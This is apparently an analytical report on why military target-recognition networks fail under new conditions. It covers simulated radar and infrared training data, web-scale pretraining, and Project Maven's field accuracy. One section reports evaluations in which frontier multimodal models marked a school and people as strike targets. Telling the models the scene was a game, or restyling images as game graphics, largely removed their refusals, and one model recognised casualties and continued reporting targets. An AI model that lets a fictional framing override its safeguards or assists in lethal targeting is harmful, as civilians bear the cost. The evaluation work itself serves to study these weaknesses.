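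Networks trained on measured MSTAR images score 99%, compared with 75% for the simulation-trained networks, but they can identify a vehicle by the patch of ground around it. A network trained on simulated images can't have learned to do this, because those images don't contain the real field. Networks trained on real images also lose accuracy when the vehicle changes. Camus and his co-authors trained networks on real images that included only one variant each of the T-72 and BMP-2, and these networks recognised other variants in 71.6% and 67.7% of cases. The simulation-trained networks scored 77.2% and 80.2% on all variants of the same two vehicles. This doesn't show that simulated images are better than real ones, because the networks trained on real images used an older design and none of the new techniques.

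Accuracy has risen since then, partly because of a second simulator. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) compares two simulators given the same 3D models and materials. MOCEM identifies simple shapes that produce strong echoes, such as plates and corners, and calculates each echo by formula. The newer simulator, Salsa, traces rays through up to five bounces. Networks trained on MOCEM images scored 80.6% on measured MSTAR images, those trained on Salsa images 86.4%, and those trained on both 87.9%. Because the 3D models and materials were the same, the difference of almost six points between MOCEM and Salsa came from how they calculate echoes. Many of the remaining errors were between two similar tanks, with 20% of T-72 images classified as T-62s.

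Salsa is also much faster than MOCEM, which took two weeks on two ordinary computers to produce the 21,600 images for the 2022 study. Salsa can produce as many in about seven minutes on one graphics card. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, used this speed to study waves that bounce between the vehicle and the ground. When they left these reflections out of the training images, the networks scored 77.9% on measured images. Simulating perfectly flat ground raised the score only to 79.4%, probably because such ground reflects too much like a mirror. Nine kinds of rough ground, tried one at a time, gave between 82.3% and 86.4%. Mixing all nine gave 86.5%, so a developer who doesn't know the real ground can do about as well as one who guesses it correctly.

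Using more rays, however, did not improve accuracy. One ray per square centimetre gave 85% accuracy, and one per square millimetre did no better, although it took about 60 times as long. An army with limited computing time should therefore simulate every important kind of echo at moderate precision and use the remaining time to produce more varied images.

The figures probably overstate performance somewhat. The team chose the ray density by comparing scores on the same measured images it used for the final results, and it was testing its own software. The 2025 paper reports similar results from a blind trial with another radar and other targets, whose measured images the team had never seen. The blind trial would be much stronger evidence, but the paper gives no figures for it.

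### Infrared images of a missing side

Rendered images can fill a known gap in a real collection of thermal images, as Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024) show in *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*. They used a US Army laboratory's night recordings of eight types of vehicle, filmed from one to two kilometres away and distributed by the US Defense Systems Information Analysis Center (DSIAC). The vehicles drove in circles, so the recordings show them from all sides.

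The researchers trained a detector on 9,000 real images of vehicles within 20 degrees of one axis, and tested it on images of vehicles within 20 degrees of the perpendicular axis. This avoids a common fault in work on the same recordings, which is to split the frames at random. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a random split puts near-copies of the training images in the test set.

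They then rendered 9,000 images of the missing orientations in a game engine, using free 3D models. They set by hand how much heat each surface gave off, to roughly match the brightness of the real vehicles. Average precision on the missing orientations rose from 90.0 to 94.6 out of 100, mostly because the network made fewer false reports of vehicles in empty background. The share of the network's decision that came from inside the box around the vehicle also rose, from 39% to 54%, so the rendered images seem to have made it rely less on the surrounding scene.

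Some confusions between vehicles became slightly more common, and the researchers tried to remove them by editing the 3D models. They used an approximation of the Shapley value to map which parts of an image led to the wrong answer. The detector sometimes mistook a civilian SUV for a BTR-70 troop carrier because the SUV's hot bonnet looked like the carrier's hot exhaust. The rendered SUV was glossier than the real one, so they dulled its surface to match, and these mistakes fell from 57 to 24. The detector also mistook the ZSU-23-4, an anti-aircraft vehicle with a hot engine at the rear, for a BTR-70, so they made the rendered engine much darker than a real one. Each edit alone raised precision to 95.7, and both together raised it to 96.1, even though the second edit made the images less realistic.

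It is not clear why the darker engine helped. The network may have had to learn other parts of the vehicle when the engine was dark, which is also the idea behind erasing a vehicle's bright points at random. This is likelier than the explanation given by Mital and colleagues, who use a simplified network in which the weight of a feature is proportional to its average strength in one class minus its average strength in the other. If a hot patch has an average strength of 0.7 in both classes, its weight is zero and it has no effect on the answer. If half the ZSU images instead show a patch of strength 0.1, the ZSU average falls to 0.4 and the weight becomes 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3. A real ZSU with a hot engine would then look less like a ZSU. Taken literally, the formula predicts more confusion, but confusion fell.

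The first gain, from 90.0 to 94.6, is fairly clean evidence that synthetic images can provide coverage, but not that the system generalises, because the researchers knew which orientations were missing and rendered exactly those. The second gain is less secure because they chose their edits by studying errors on the test images. Testing on new recordings would show how much of that gain remains.

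### Mixing synthetic images with real ones

RarePlanes, a collection of satellite images that Jacob Shermeyer and colleagues published in 2021, helps show how many real images synthetic ones can replace. It combines 253 real satellite scenes containing about 14,700 labelled aircraft with 50,000 synthetic images containing about 630,000. Detectors trained only on the synthetic images did clearly worse on real images than detectors trained on real ones. Further training on about a tenth of the real images made up most of the difference.

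This is a considerable saving for a force that has some real images but can't afford to label many. The result is weaker evidence about performance in unfamiliar conditions, because the real images in training and testing came from the same type of satellite. The method also doesn't help with an aircraft that no satellite has photographed.

The approach isn't certain to work in radar. In *Graph pretraining approach to utilize synthetic data for SAR ATR*, Parks, Gauch and colleagues (2024) tried two standard ways of transferring what a network had learned from simulated images to a limited number of measured ones. Neither solved the problem, so they proposed a different form of pretraining.

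### Images from learned models

A learned generator needs no equations for radar echoes or heat. A common design is the generative adversarial network, in which one network edits simulated images while a second learns to distinguish them from measured ones, and training them against each other improves both. Camus and his co-authors report that classifiers trained on these refined images have reached almost 95% accuracy on measured radar images. However, the generator needs measured images to imitate, and it could not refine vehicle types missing from its training data. It is therefore least useful for an enemy launcher that nobody has imaged.

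Some methods need only unlabelled measured images, which a force may have from routine surveillance. They try to make a network's internal features similar for simulated and measured images, as some domain generalisation methods do across other conditions. *Boosting SAR ATR with simulated data* points out that existing methods of this type lose features that distinguish the classes.

Weather is a better subject for learned models, because an army can photograph snow on its own vehicles and apply the result to others. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, describes a network G that takes an ordinary image x and a setting δ and returns the same scene with, for example, more or less snow. Training then looks for the classifier that minimises

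average over images of max over δ of L(G(x, δ), y),

where L is the classification error and y the correct label. In other words, the classifier practises on whichever version of the weather it finds hardest. Robey tested this on traffic signs in snow, haze and rain, and included conditions more severe than those in training. Classifiers trained with the weather model coped better with the harsher weather than ordinary ones did.

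This is a real extension beyond the training images, but only from light snow to heavier snow. Fog is a different kind of distortion, and Mintun and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit shrinks as the distortions become less alike. Snow can also become heavy enough to hide the vehicle completely, and then no training can help.

### What the makers of a simulator leave out

A simulator varies only what its makers thought to vary, so it can omit something important, such as camouflage nets. A plan for collecting real images can have the same gap, but the images also include some things that nobody planned, such as mud or a missing fender.

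Defenders of scene randomisation reply that the list need not be complete. In the example of tanks on gravel and trucks on grass, the weight of the ground was the logarithm of its odds of being right. If the computer chooses the ground at random, the ground matches the label half the time, so its weight is ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0. They argue that randomising enough of the scene leaves the vehicle's shape as the only reliable cue, and that a recogniser that uses shape should cope with backgrounds that nobody simulated.

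The argument has a gap, because errors in the 3D model stay constant along with the vehicle's shape. Every simulated image of the BTR-60 troop carrier in the 2022 study came from a model whose rear spoilers were too high, which produced strong echoes that the real vehicle doesn't have. The network could easily learn to identify a BTR-60 by those echoes. It recognised only 59% of the real ones, compared with 75% of all vehicles. Model errors can't be the only explanation, though, because it recognised 82% of the D7 bulldozers even though that model was 30 centimetres too long and had its blade in the wrong position. Using several different models of each vehicle would weaken any cue that came from one of them.

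The measured results partly support each side. The T-72 result is good evidence for randomisation. The training images showed one variant with its turret in one position, yet the network recognised 77% of the images of three real variants. Nobody had simulated those differences, although erasing bright points may have prepared the network for some of them. The objection is supported by the 2026 networks that lacked reflections between vehicle and ground. Adversarial training and randomised ground brightness, noise, resolution and position did not make up for the missing reflections. These networks misidentified 22% of images, compared with about 14% for the best networks that had the reflections.

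In Camus and colleagues' test of robustness to new ground, networks trained on one kind of simulated ground lost 3.7 points on the others, while networks trained on all nine kinds averaged 93.6%. But the test used simulated images with fresh samples of the same nine kinds, so it doesn't show how networks trained on all nine would perform on a new kind. Training on eight kinds and testing on the ninth would measure this directly, and would be easy with Salsa. *IRASNet* describes another useful design, which changes the background only in SAMPLE's measured test images, so that a network trained on simulated images hasn't been trained on the new backgrounds.

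A larger limitation is that the measured vehicles in the published MSTAR and SAMPLE tests stood in the open, in images from the 1990s. An accuracy of 87% on those images is weak evidence of how well a network would recognise a vehicle beside a factory or under trees, where every network tested on ATRNet-STAR did badly after training on real images of simpler scenes. Camus and colleagues plan to add trees, bushes, turning turrets and removable fuel tanks to their simulations. Each addition will fix one omission. To learn whether randomisation also helps with the remaining omissions, an army could simulate vehicles it owns without any trees, train a recogniser on those images, and then test it on images from a radar flown over the real vehicles in a wood.

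## Pretraining on very large image collections

The public web holds billions of photographs, including cars in fog, lorries under snow and tanks on parade, whereas a simulator contains only what its makers put in. Developers can first train a network on such a collection (pretraining) and then adapt it to a military task with the few labelled images they have (fine-tuning). This covers more conditions than any other kind of training, so it offers the best chance of fixing brittleness through breadth alone. Results with ordinary photographs are encouraging, but those with radar are few and so far disappointing.

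### How pretraining works

Nobody could label billions of images by hand, so pretraining uses information that is already in the data. One method uses captions. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million web images and the text that accompanied them. It has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a text. For a batch of N pairs, the training procedure calculates the similarity s_ij between image i and caption j, and reduces

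L = −(1/N) · Σ_i log [ exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) ],

together with the same expression with images and captions swapped. The loss falls as each image becomes more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. "Truck in fog" and "truck at noon" share a word, so their images need something in common. They also differ, so the network has a reason to represent the fog separately from the truck.

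Another method, masked image modelling, needs no text. It hides parts of each image and trains the network to predict them from the rest.

To adapt the network, developers add a last layer that gives a score to each military class, then fine-tune on their own images. This can help in conditions those images lack. Suppose that the network's internal features are the sum of a part o for the object and a part c for the condition. The difference between the scores for "tank" and "truck" is then

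(w_tank − w_truck) · (o + c),

where the w's are the weights of the last layer. Say the object part contributes +1 for a tank and −1 for a truck. If fog contributes −1.5, a tank in fog ends up at −0.5 and the answer is "truck". If pretraining has given fog a direction of its own, unrelated to the one that separates the vehicles, fog contributes nothing and the answer stays right, even though the fine-tuning images were all taken in clear weather. A network trained from scratch on those images would have had no reason to keep the two apart.

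By the same argument, pretraining helps with fog only if the web collection contains fog, or something that looks like it, and fine-tuning doesn't destroy the separation, as it sometimes does. And if every tank in the fine-tuning images stands on gravel, a pretrained network may already have an excellent feature for gravel that the last layer can immediately use to identify tanks.

### Six distortions that are rare on the web

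The usual evidence that web-scale pretraining helps was a high score on ImageNet-C, the set of blurred, noisy and otherwise distorted photographs that Rusak and colleagues used. Such distortions were new to networks trained only on ImageNet. But the web is full of blurred and heavily compressed pictures, so a web-trained network may score well only because its training images included similar distortions. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced a new test of civilian photographs with six artificial distortions that should be rare even in LAION, the public web collection it is named after.

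They took 273 photographs for each of 16 classes, such as dog, boat and chair, and applied every distortion at five strengths, which gave about 131,000 images. They tested 58 vision networks. Nineteen students also classified 600 images each in a darkened laboratory, 11,400 trials in all. Each image appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the student then had two seconds to click on a class. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five strengths. "Best network" is the highest score among the 16 vision networks with individually published results.

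| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | Average person | Best person | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | rebuilds it from small unrelated pictures of matching colour | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Vertical lines | redraws it as short, bent strokes | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Glitched | shifts parts sideways and separates the colours | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | brightens and darkens alternate squares | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
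| Geometric shapes | covers it with squares, circles and stars | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | covers it with patches of other photographs | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

The best network, a very large one called EVA-G, averaged 67.5% accuracy on the distorted photographs. People averaged 47.0%, or 55.2% if only the best person's score on each distortion is counted. This is a large change from the 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues, seven years earlier, in which people did better than networks on most distortions. The change doesn't apply to older designs. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet was right on 81.2% of ordinary photographs but on 19.9% of the distorted ones.

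Much of the networks' lead comes from the two distortions that cover the object. The shapes and stickers hide more than 60% of it at their weakest and more than 90% at their strongest. Li and colleagues suspect that some networks classify these images using the bits of background that stay visible. Recognising a boat by the water around it is a shortcut that a military buyer should not count as robustness. On the three distortions that scramble the picture without covering it (mosaic, vertical lines and glitched), the second-best network, EVA02, averaged 63.3%, about the same as the best people's 64.0%. This comparison somewhat favours the networks, because it compares the best of dozens of networks with the best of about six people per distortion, and each student saw only two of the six distortions.

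The researchers give three reasons for thinking the new test's distortions were unfamiliar to the networks. They easily found web images resembling the old distortions. The networks' scores had levelled off on the old test but varied widely on the new one. And a statistical distance between LAION's images and the test images was about 70 for the new test, compared with about 40 for the old. None of these reasons is conclusive. A distortion can be hard because it destroys information rather than because it is unfamiliar, and the researchers calculated the distance with a CLIP network, the same kind of network they were testing. Photo mosaics and glitch art also exist online, so it is safer to call the new distortions rare than unseen.

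The networks also make different mistakes from people. Li and colleagues measured this with

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of images on which a network and a person are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share expected if their errors were independent. A value of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images. The values they found were all below about 0.45. Suppose that a network and an analyst are each right on 60% of images and that κ is 0.3. The analyst would then be right on 42% of the images the network got wrong, so a second look would be worthwhile. However, the analyst would also be a poor judge of which images the network is likely to get wrong.

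It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from the size of the collection. A medium-sized network pretrained on billions of LAION images and captions averaged 36.4%. Another network of similar size, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a labelled collection of about 14 million photographs, averaged 47.1%. The LAION network divides each image into coarser squares, which may explain part of the difference, but pretraining on billions of images evidently doesn't guarantee a robust network. EVA-G and EVA02 themselves trained on only about 30 million and 38 million images, learning to predict the features that a CLIP-type network would compute for hidden parts of each image. They therefore benefited indirectly from the larger web collections used to train CLIP-type networks.

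### Fine-tuning on the exact distortions

A low score could mean that the distortion has removed everything useful from the image. To rule this out, Li and colleagues fine-tuned one large network, pretrained on two billion LAION images, on more than 336,000 ImageNet photographs with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic, from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers. On the strongest vertical lines, where people had beaten every network before fine-tuning, it rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. Accuracy on undistorted photographs fell from 99.8% to 99.2%.

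The size of the Stickers gain is uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. The breakdown by strength averages about 45% before fine-tuning and 61% after. This network's other reported gains are mostly consistent between tables, except for the starting score for geometric shapes.

The experiment confirms that targeted retraining can fix a known weakness, even in a network with very broad pretraining. It also shows that the distorted images contained a lot of information that the network couldn't use until it was fine-tuned on such images. It doesn't show whether the improvement extends to new kinds of distortion, because the fine-tuning images included all six. Fine-tuning on five and testing on the sixth would have tested this. Li and colleagues don't recommend their fine-tuning as a way to make networks robust. They think the network probably learned cues that people would not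 use, and they ask others to keep the test images out of training.

The older test remains a fair guide for a buyer choosing between networks. Among 40 networks that were at least moderately robust, the rankings on the two tests had a correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.66, so they put about five out of six pairs of networks in the same order. But the buyer wouldn't know which pairs were ordered differently.

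### Generalisation or familiarity

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether web-trained networks do well only because they have seen similar images, in which case their robustness would not extend beyond what the web covers. They removed from the web collection the images that were more similar to the test images than anything in ImageNet was, and retrained CLIP on the rest. Performance did not drop significantly, and the retrained networks remained far more robust than ImageNet-trained networks that did equally well on ordinary photographs. Near-copies of the test images therefore can't explain CLIP's advantage on their own.

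A year later, Prasanna Mayilvahanan, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues were more pessimistic, arguing in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that web-scale training creates an illusion of generalisation. They sorted LAION images by style and trained CLIP networks only on natural photographs, without paintings, drawings or other renditions. They found that much of the earlier success on renditions depended on having renditions in the training data. Wieland Brendel is an author of both papers and of *LAION-C*, so the two papers hardly represent rival camps.

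The two results are compatible because the studies removed different training images. For a test image such as a sketch of a dog, the 2023 study removed the most similar images, probably other sketches of dogs, but left many sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. The 2024 study removed every sketch. A network that can combine "sketch" with "dog" can still recognize the test image after the first removal, but not after the second. Similarly, the simulated robot arm handled new combinations once its training had included every pair of settings.

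On this reading, web pretraining helps by covering a huge number of conditions and by letting a network combine a familiar condition with a familiar object even if it has never seen them together. Alex Fang and colleagues provided some support for the first benefit in 2022, when they traced most of CLIP's robustness to the diversity of its training images and little of it to the captions. *LAION-C* suggests that networks can also generalise somewhat to conditions almost entirely missing from their training data, since the best ones matched people on scrambled images. But fine-tuning one of those networks added more than 40 points on vertical lines, so this generalisation is far from complete.

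Objects can be missing too. In 2024 Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues counted how often the things in various test sets appeared in the pretraining data of 34 models. They found that accuracy rose roughly as

accuracy = α + β · log₁₀ n,

where n is the number of pretraining images that show the thing in question. If going from 100 images to 1,000 adds ten points, the next ten points take 10,000. A T-72 tank appears in countless photographs, but a new missile launcher may appear in a few dozen, mostly taken from the side at a parade. For the launcher, a force would gain more from a small collection of its own than from another billion web images.

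All this evidence comes from civilian images. It implies that pretraining should help most with visible-light images of common vehicles in ordinary bad weather, less with camouflage nets or near-vertical views of rare equipment, and least with sensors whose images hardly appear on the web.

### Radar, heat and the view from above

The web has very few radar images, so researchers have pretrained networks on their own radar collections. SARATR-X, one of the best-known of these networks, learned by masked image modelling from about 180,000 SAR images. Shaya fine-tuned it and compared it with ConvNeXt, a network pretrained on photographs. For the comparison, Shaya again blacked out either the vehicle or the background.

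| Test | Input | SARATR-X | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | full image | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| MSTAR | background only | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | full image | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | background only | 67.5% | 63.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | full image | 16.8% | 22.8% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | vehicle only | 26.1% | 30.8% |

SARATR-X and ConvNeXt scored equally well on full images from familiar scenes. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored four to six points higher in every training run, so it had learned more about the ground. A buyer could not have seen this from the ordinary score alone. In new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8%, and like ConvNeXt it did better with the background hidden.

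Shaya offers a possible explanation, which he has not tested. To predict hidden parts of a radar image, a network must learn what terrain looks like, but the terrain that identifies vehicles within one collection is misleading in the next. This is plausible because a typical box around a vehicle in ATRNet-STAR takes up only about 12% of the image. If SARATR-X's pretraining images were similar, almost nine-tenths of what it was trained to predict was ground. Pretraining that hid mainly the vehicles might do better, but would need images with boxes marked around them.

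The official ATRNet-STAR benchmark ranks SARATR-X above ConvNeXt in new scenes, at 19.5% to 16.5%. This is the reverse of Shaya's ranking, so the order there depends on the fine-tuning, and his results do not establish that radar pretraining is worse than photographic pretraining. Shaya tried one fine-tuning method without searching for better settings, and he had to enlarge the images from 128 to 224 pixels to fit SARATR-X. However, neither network comes close to solving the change of scene in either set of results.

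These results also don't test web-scale pretraining in radar. LAION's two-billion-image collection is more than 10,000 times the size of SARATR-X's. No public radar collection is close to that size, and a bigger one would not help much if it showed the same few fields. In early tests on MSTAR, Shaya used fixed features from CLIP and from SARCLIP, a radar counterpart. Both did much worse than networks he had fully fine-tuned.

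Thermal images should be an intermediate case. They share outlines with photographs, but their brightness represents heat, so a pretrained feature for a wheel's shape may carry over while one for its dark colour will not. Overhead images in visible light are closer to those on the web. Meta trained one version of its DINOv3 network (2025) on about 1.7 billion web images and another on 493 million satellite images. The satellite version was better at estimating tree height, but the web version was better at several tasks that involved distinguishing types of object or land cover. Broad pretraining can therefore carry over to a new viewpoint, at least for civilian subjects photographed in visible light.

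### General models asked to mark targets

General models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 receive the broadest training. They accept images as well as text and can mark objects in a picture without fine-tuning. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), by the US AI evaluation company Vals AI, describes tests of such models on military scenes. The company mainly wanted to find out whether the models would help at all.

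The tests had three parts. In the first, Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov built a virtual battlefield set in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, civilians, journalists, medics and ambulances, and asked models to mark targets in frames from almost 200 camera positions. In the second, models reported whether people were visible in a long series of drone images. Each time a model reported people, a strike followed and the model was shown the aftermath. The third part used real satellite images of Minab, where US missiles struck a school next to a military complex in February 2026.

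Vals AI warns that it did not set out to measure how accurately the models pick targets, whether their choices would be lawful in war, or how well they would do in actual US military work. It also did not establish how effective the models would be in a deployed weapon. Its figures therefore can't be compared with the 25% in Simpson's account or the accuracies measured on radar images.

GPT-6 Astra marked at least one target in 6% of its responses to drone images, according to the Albanian news site Albeu. When the researchers told it that the scene came from a computer game, the figure rose to 92%. Mentioning a game doesn't change what the image shows, so the difference comes from the model's willingness to answer, not its ability to recognise vehicles.

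The Minab results are harder to interpret. The next table gives the share of trials in which each model marked the school. A trial counted if the model's box covered the building or its point fell inside the outline, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*.

| Model | Plain request | Told it was a game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 72% |
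| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41% | 44% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 34% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 31% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 28% |

The two figures for Claude Opus 5.5 come from 22 and 23 trials out of 32, according to IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed*, so they differ by one trial. The other percentages are also consistent with 32 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be as high as about 9% even if the observed rate is zero.

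The marks alone can't show how often recognition was at fault. A model that leaves the school unmarked may have recognised it, or may have declined to mark anything. The OpenAI models scored zero before the game request but marked the school in 28% to 41% of trials after it, so the zeros aren't good evidence of excellent recognition. A model that marks the school may have taken it for a barracks, assumed that it belonged to the complex despite the wall between them, or recognised it as a school and marked it anyway. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* treats the marks as errors of identification. In the same article, an Anthropic spokesperson says that the evaluation assesses image recognition, not the model's competence in any real military operation.

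In at least one case, Kimi K3.1 Pro correctly recognised casualties and carried on. After an image of a strike's aftermath, its written reasoning included the words "Humans visible lying ground", and it reported a person there. More training images of casualties would not change this behaviour, because recognition was clearly not the problem.

Testers could separate the two faults by first asking the model what the building in each image is, in a conversation that never mentions targets. If the model labels a school "barracks", it has a recognition problem, and training on images of schools beside military sites might help. If it labels the building "school" but marks it when someone asks for targets, the remedy is to change what the model refuses or how it distinguishes lawful targets from other objects.

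Differences between versions of a model should be interpreted with the same care. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, marked a target in 6% of satellite responses and Opus 5.5 in 92%, while xAI's Grok models fell from 44% to 13%. Vals AI's researchers link Anthropic's increase to a new version of the document that sets out how Claude should behave. They have not proved the link, and better vision may have contributed, but changes in the ability to recognise targets are unlikely to explain both a rise at one company and a fall at another within a year.

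A model's refusals can also be brittle. When the researchers restyled the drone images to look like game graphics, keeping the details that matter for targeting, Claude Opus 5.5's refusal rate in one series fell from about 90% to about 20%. The restyling is a distribution shift like those that make recognition systems fail, but here it weakened a safeguard.

Even a general model with excellent recognition would be hard to use on a drone. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* predicts that the most sophisticated models will need computing power outside the aircraft, so they would depend on radio links that an enemy can jam. Models small enough to run on board have narrower capabilities. An armed force may therefore be unable to use the most robust models where it most needs them.

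It could still use them indirectly. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* reports that the researchers see a more immediate risk in people using large models to label combat video and then training small targeting systems on the labels. Such a system could learn the large model's mistakes. If the large model mislabelled one image in ten at random, the small one could still learn the right pattern from the other nine. But if the large model labelled every ambulance as a target, the small one would learn to do the same, and a test set labelled by the same large model would count those answers as correct. People therefore need to label at least the test images.

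## Retraining in war, when the enemy adapts

In the experiments so far, researchers changed the images once, then kept them fixed while they retrained. Conditions rarely stay fixed for an armed force. Its recognisers may move from desert to jungle to snow within a few years, and an enemy can cover or rebuild its vehicles while the last batch of images is still unlabelled. The longest public record of such moves between environments comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video.

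### Maven's accuracy from theatre to theatre

Accounts of Maven's first trials differ. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, puts accuracy at about 80% for people, vehicles and types of building a week after combat trials began. Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026) reports that more than half of early detections in Somalia were wrong and that special operators disconnected the software. Both could be true if they measure different things. For example, if a recogniser finds 80% of 100 real objects but also reports 90 that aren't there, only 47% of its reports are correct.

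Most of the later figures come from Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (W. W. Norton, 2026) and from interviews she gave about it. The book draws on more than 200 interviews. The table also includes Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024.

| Where or when | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| Afghanistan | about 70% |
| Philippines | 30% or lower |
| Ukraine, early 2022, before retraining | 10% to 30% |
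| Pentagon figures published in 2024, overall | about 60% (human analysts: 84%) |
| Same figures, bad weather or poor visibility | below 30% |

*Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of the book, attributes the fall in the Philippines to people walking in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that the objects were different too, so the background may not explain the whole fall. In Ukraine, the software failed to recognise objects in snow. It also couldn't tell intact tanks from ones with their turrets blown off, which made it useless for assessing damage after a strike.

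Manson adds that everything trained in the desert or in the Philippines quickly failed in Ukraine. This is the closest thing in the public record to a field test of whether training carries over to a new environment. But the targets in Ukraine were unfamiliar as well as the scenery, and no public source gives the number of images or the method for counting successes.

The 2024 figures also reached the public through journalists. Air Force Times reports less than 30% for adverse conditions in general. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, another summary of Bloomberg's report, notes that the training data emphasised deserts. The comparison with human analysts is valuable because Maven's developers had long lacked one. According to Manson, they struggled to judge their algorithms partly because nobody had measured how well people did the same job.

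A recogniser that is less accurate than an analyst can still find more targets, because it can examine far more images. Suppose analysts have time for 5% of the images and find 84% of the targets in them. They would find about 4% of all the targets, while software that examines every image with 60% accuracy would find 60%. Software can also be faster. In Afghanistan, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the area of a planned strike, and Maven later detected him in the same video in less than a second.

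Long after Maven entered service in Ukraine, it still produced ten false detections per square kilometre, according to The Economist's review. Over 1,000 square kilometres, that would be 10,000 false detections. If the area held 100 vehicles and the software found 60 of them, analysts would have to check about 168 detections for each real vehicle it had found.

### Retraining for Ukraine and for the Pacific

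After Russia invaded in February 2022, the US military collected more satellite images and focused on the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes officers calling Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division to ask for better algorithms, which the companies retrained overnight. The detection scores "started to come back up", she told The Wire China, "But that took time." She gave no final score. The 60% published in 2024 may include some of the improvement, but it comes from a different test, so the difference between the two figures does not measure what retraining achieved.

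Kraus reports that by May 2022 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing the locations of possible targets to Ukraine, 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest. These numbers show that the system had become useful, but they are a poor measure of its accuracy because they also depend on how many vehicles Russia had in the area and how many reports people checked.

The tank column was also a narrow source of training images. Vehicles lined up on one road in late winter share a background, a season and a formation, and a network could learn to rely on all three. By April, the same tanks might be on mud or among leafy trees, so some of the new training data would be out of date even if the Russians had changed nothing.

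According to the review, training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, and developers cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. If each of those needed its own 10,000 images, the total would be about 240,000. In the Army's simulated trial, eight images were enough to teach a recogniser one new class, but the recogniser already worked and the failure was very narrow.

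Labelling has been a persistent problem. Maven first used volunteers from the armed services, who labelled inconsistently and sometimes wrote expletives on the images. Companies then took over, with varying success. Manson puts the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's current labelling contract at $700 million.

The Pentagon has tried to collect the data for a possible war with China in advance. In 2023 it began a large effort to photograph Chinese ships. The developers of a submarine-hunting algorithm wanted data from the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft, but found that the crews wiped their hard drives after every mission. The developers eventually obtained P-8 data and added hundreds of thousands of inputs from ships, buoys, ports and infrared sensors.

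The results seem mixed. Officials showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the software could recognise a Chinese destroyer, but Manson says that its accuracy is still not where anyone would want it, despite enormous amounts of data. Getting the software to work on drones has gone worse, partly because it has to fit many different aircraft and boats. In Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson describes sea spray on a drone boat's lens interrupting the tracking of a ship. Training on more images of spray might help a little, but a second camera would probably help more, because a covered lens may leave nothing to recognise.

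No newer accuracy figure for Maven appears to be public. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, collected what is known in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* It gives figures for speed, users and strikes, including more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, but none for accuracy. In 2025, the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that 20 people using Maven had matched a targeting cell of 2,000 from the Iraq war, according to Breaking Defense. That is a large saving in staff, but it doesn't show whether the recogniser now works in snow.

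### Ukraine's combat images

Ukraine's drones film the war every day, so it doesn't have to send satellites or aircraft to a distant theatre to collect data. Antoniuk's *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (2026) reports that thousands of cameras and infrared sensors record tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. People label selected frames. The defence ministry says it has millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights, and uses them to train networks that detect targets on the ground and in the air. ArmyInform's *Ukraine Becomes the First in the World to Open Access* (2026) reports that these networks already work inside Delta, Ukraine's battlefield information system.

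Drone makers also collect information in person. The Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War* concludes that "there is no such thing as a final product" and describes teams of technicians who travel to the front, learn what has stopped working and make upgrades.

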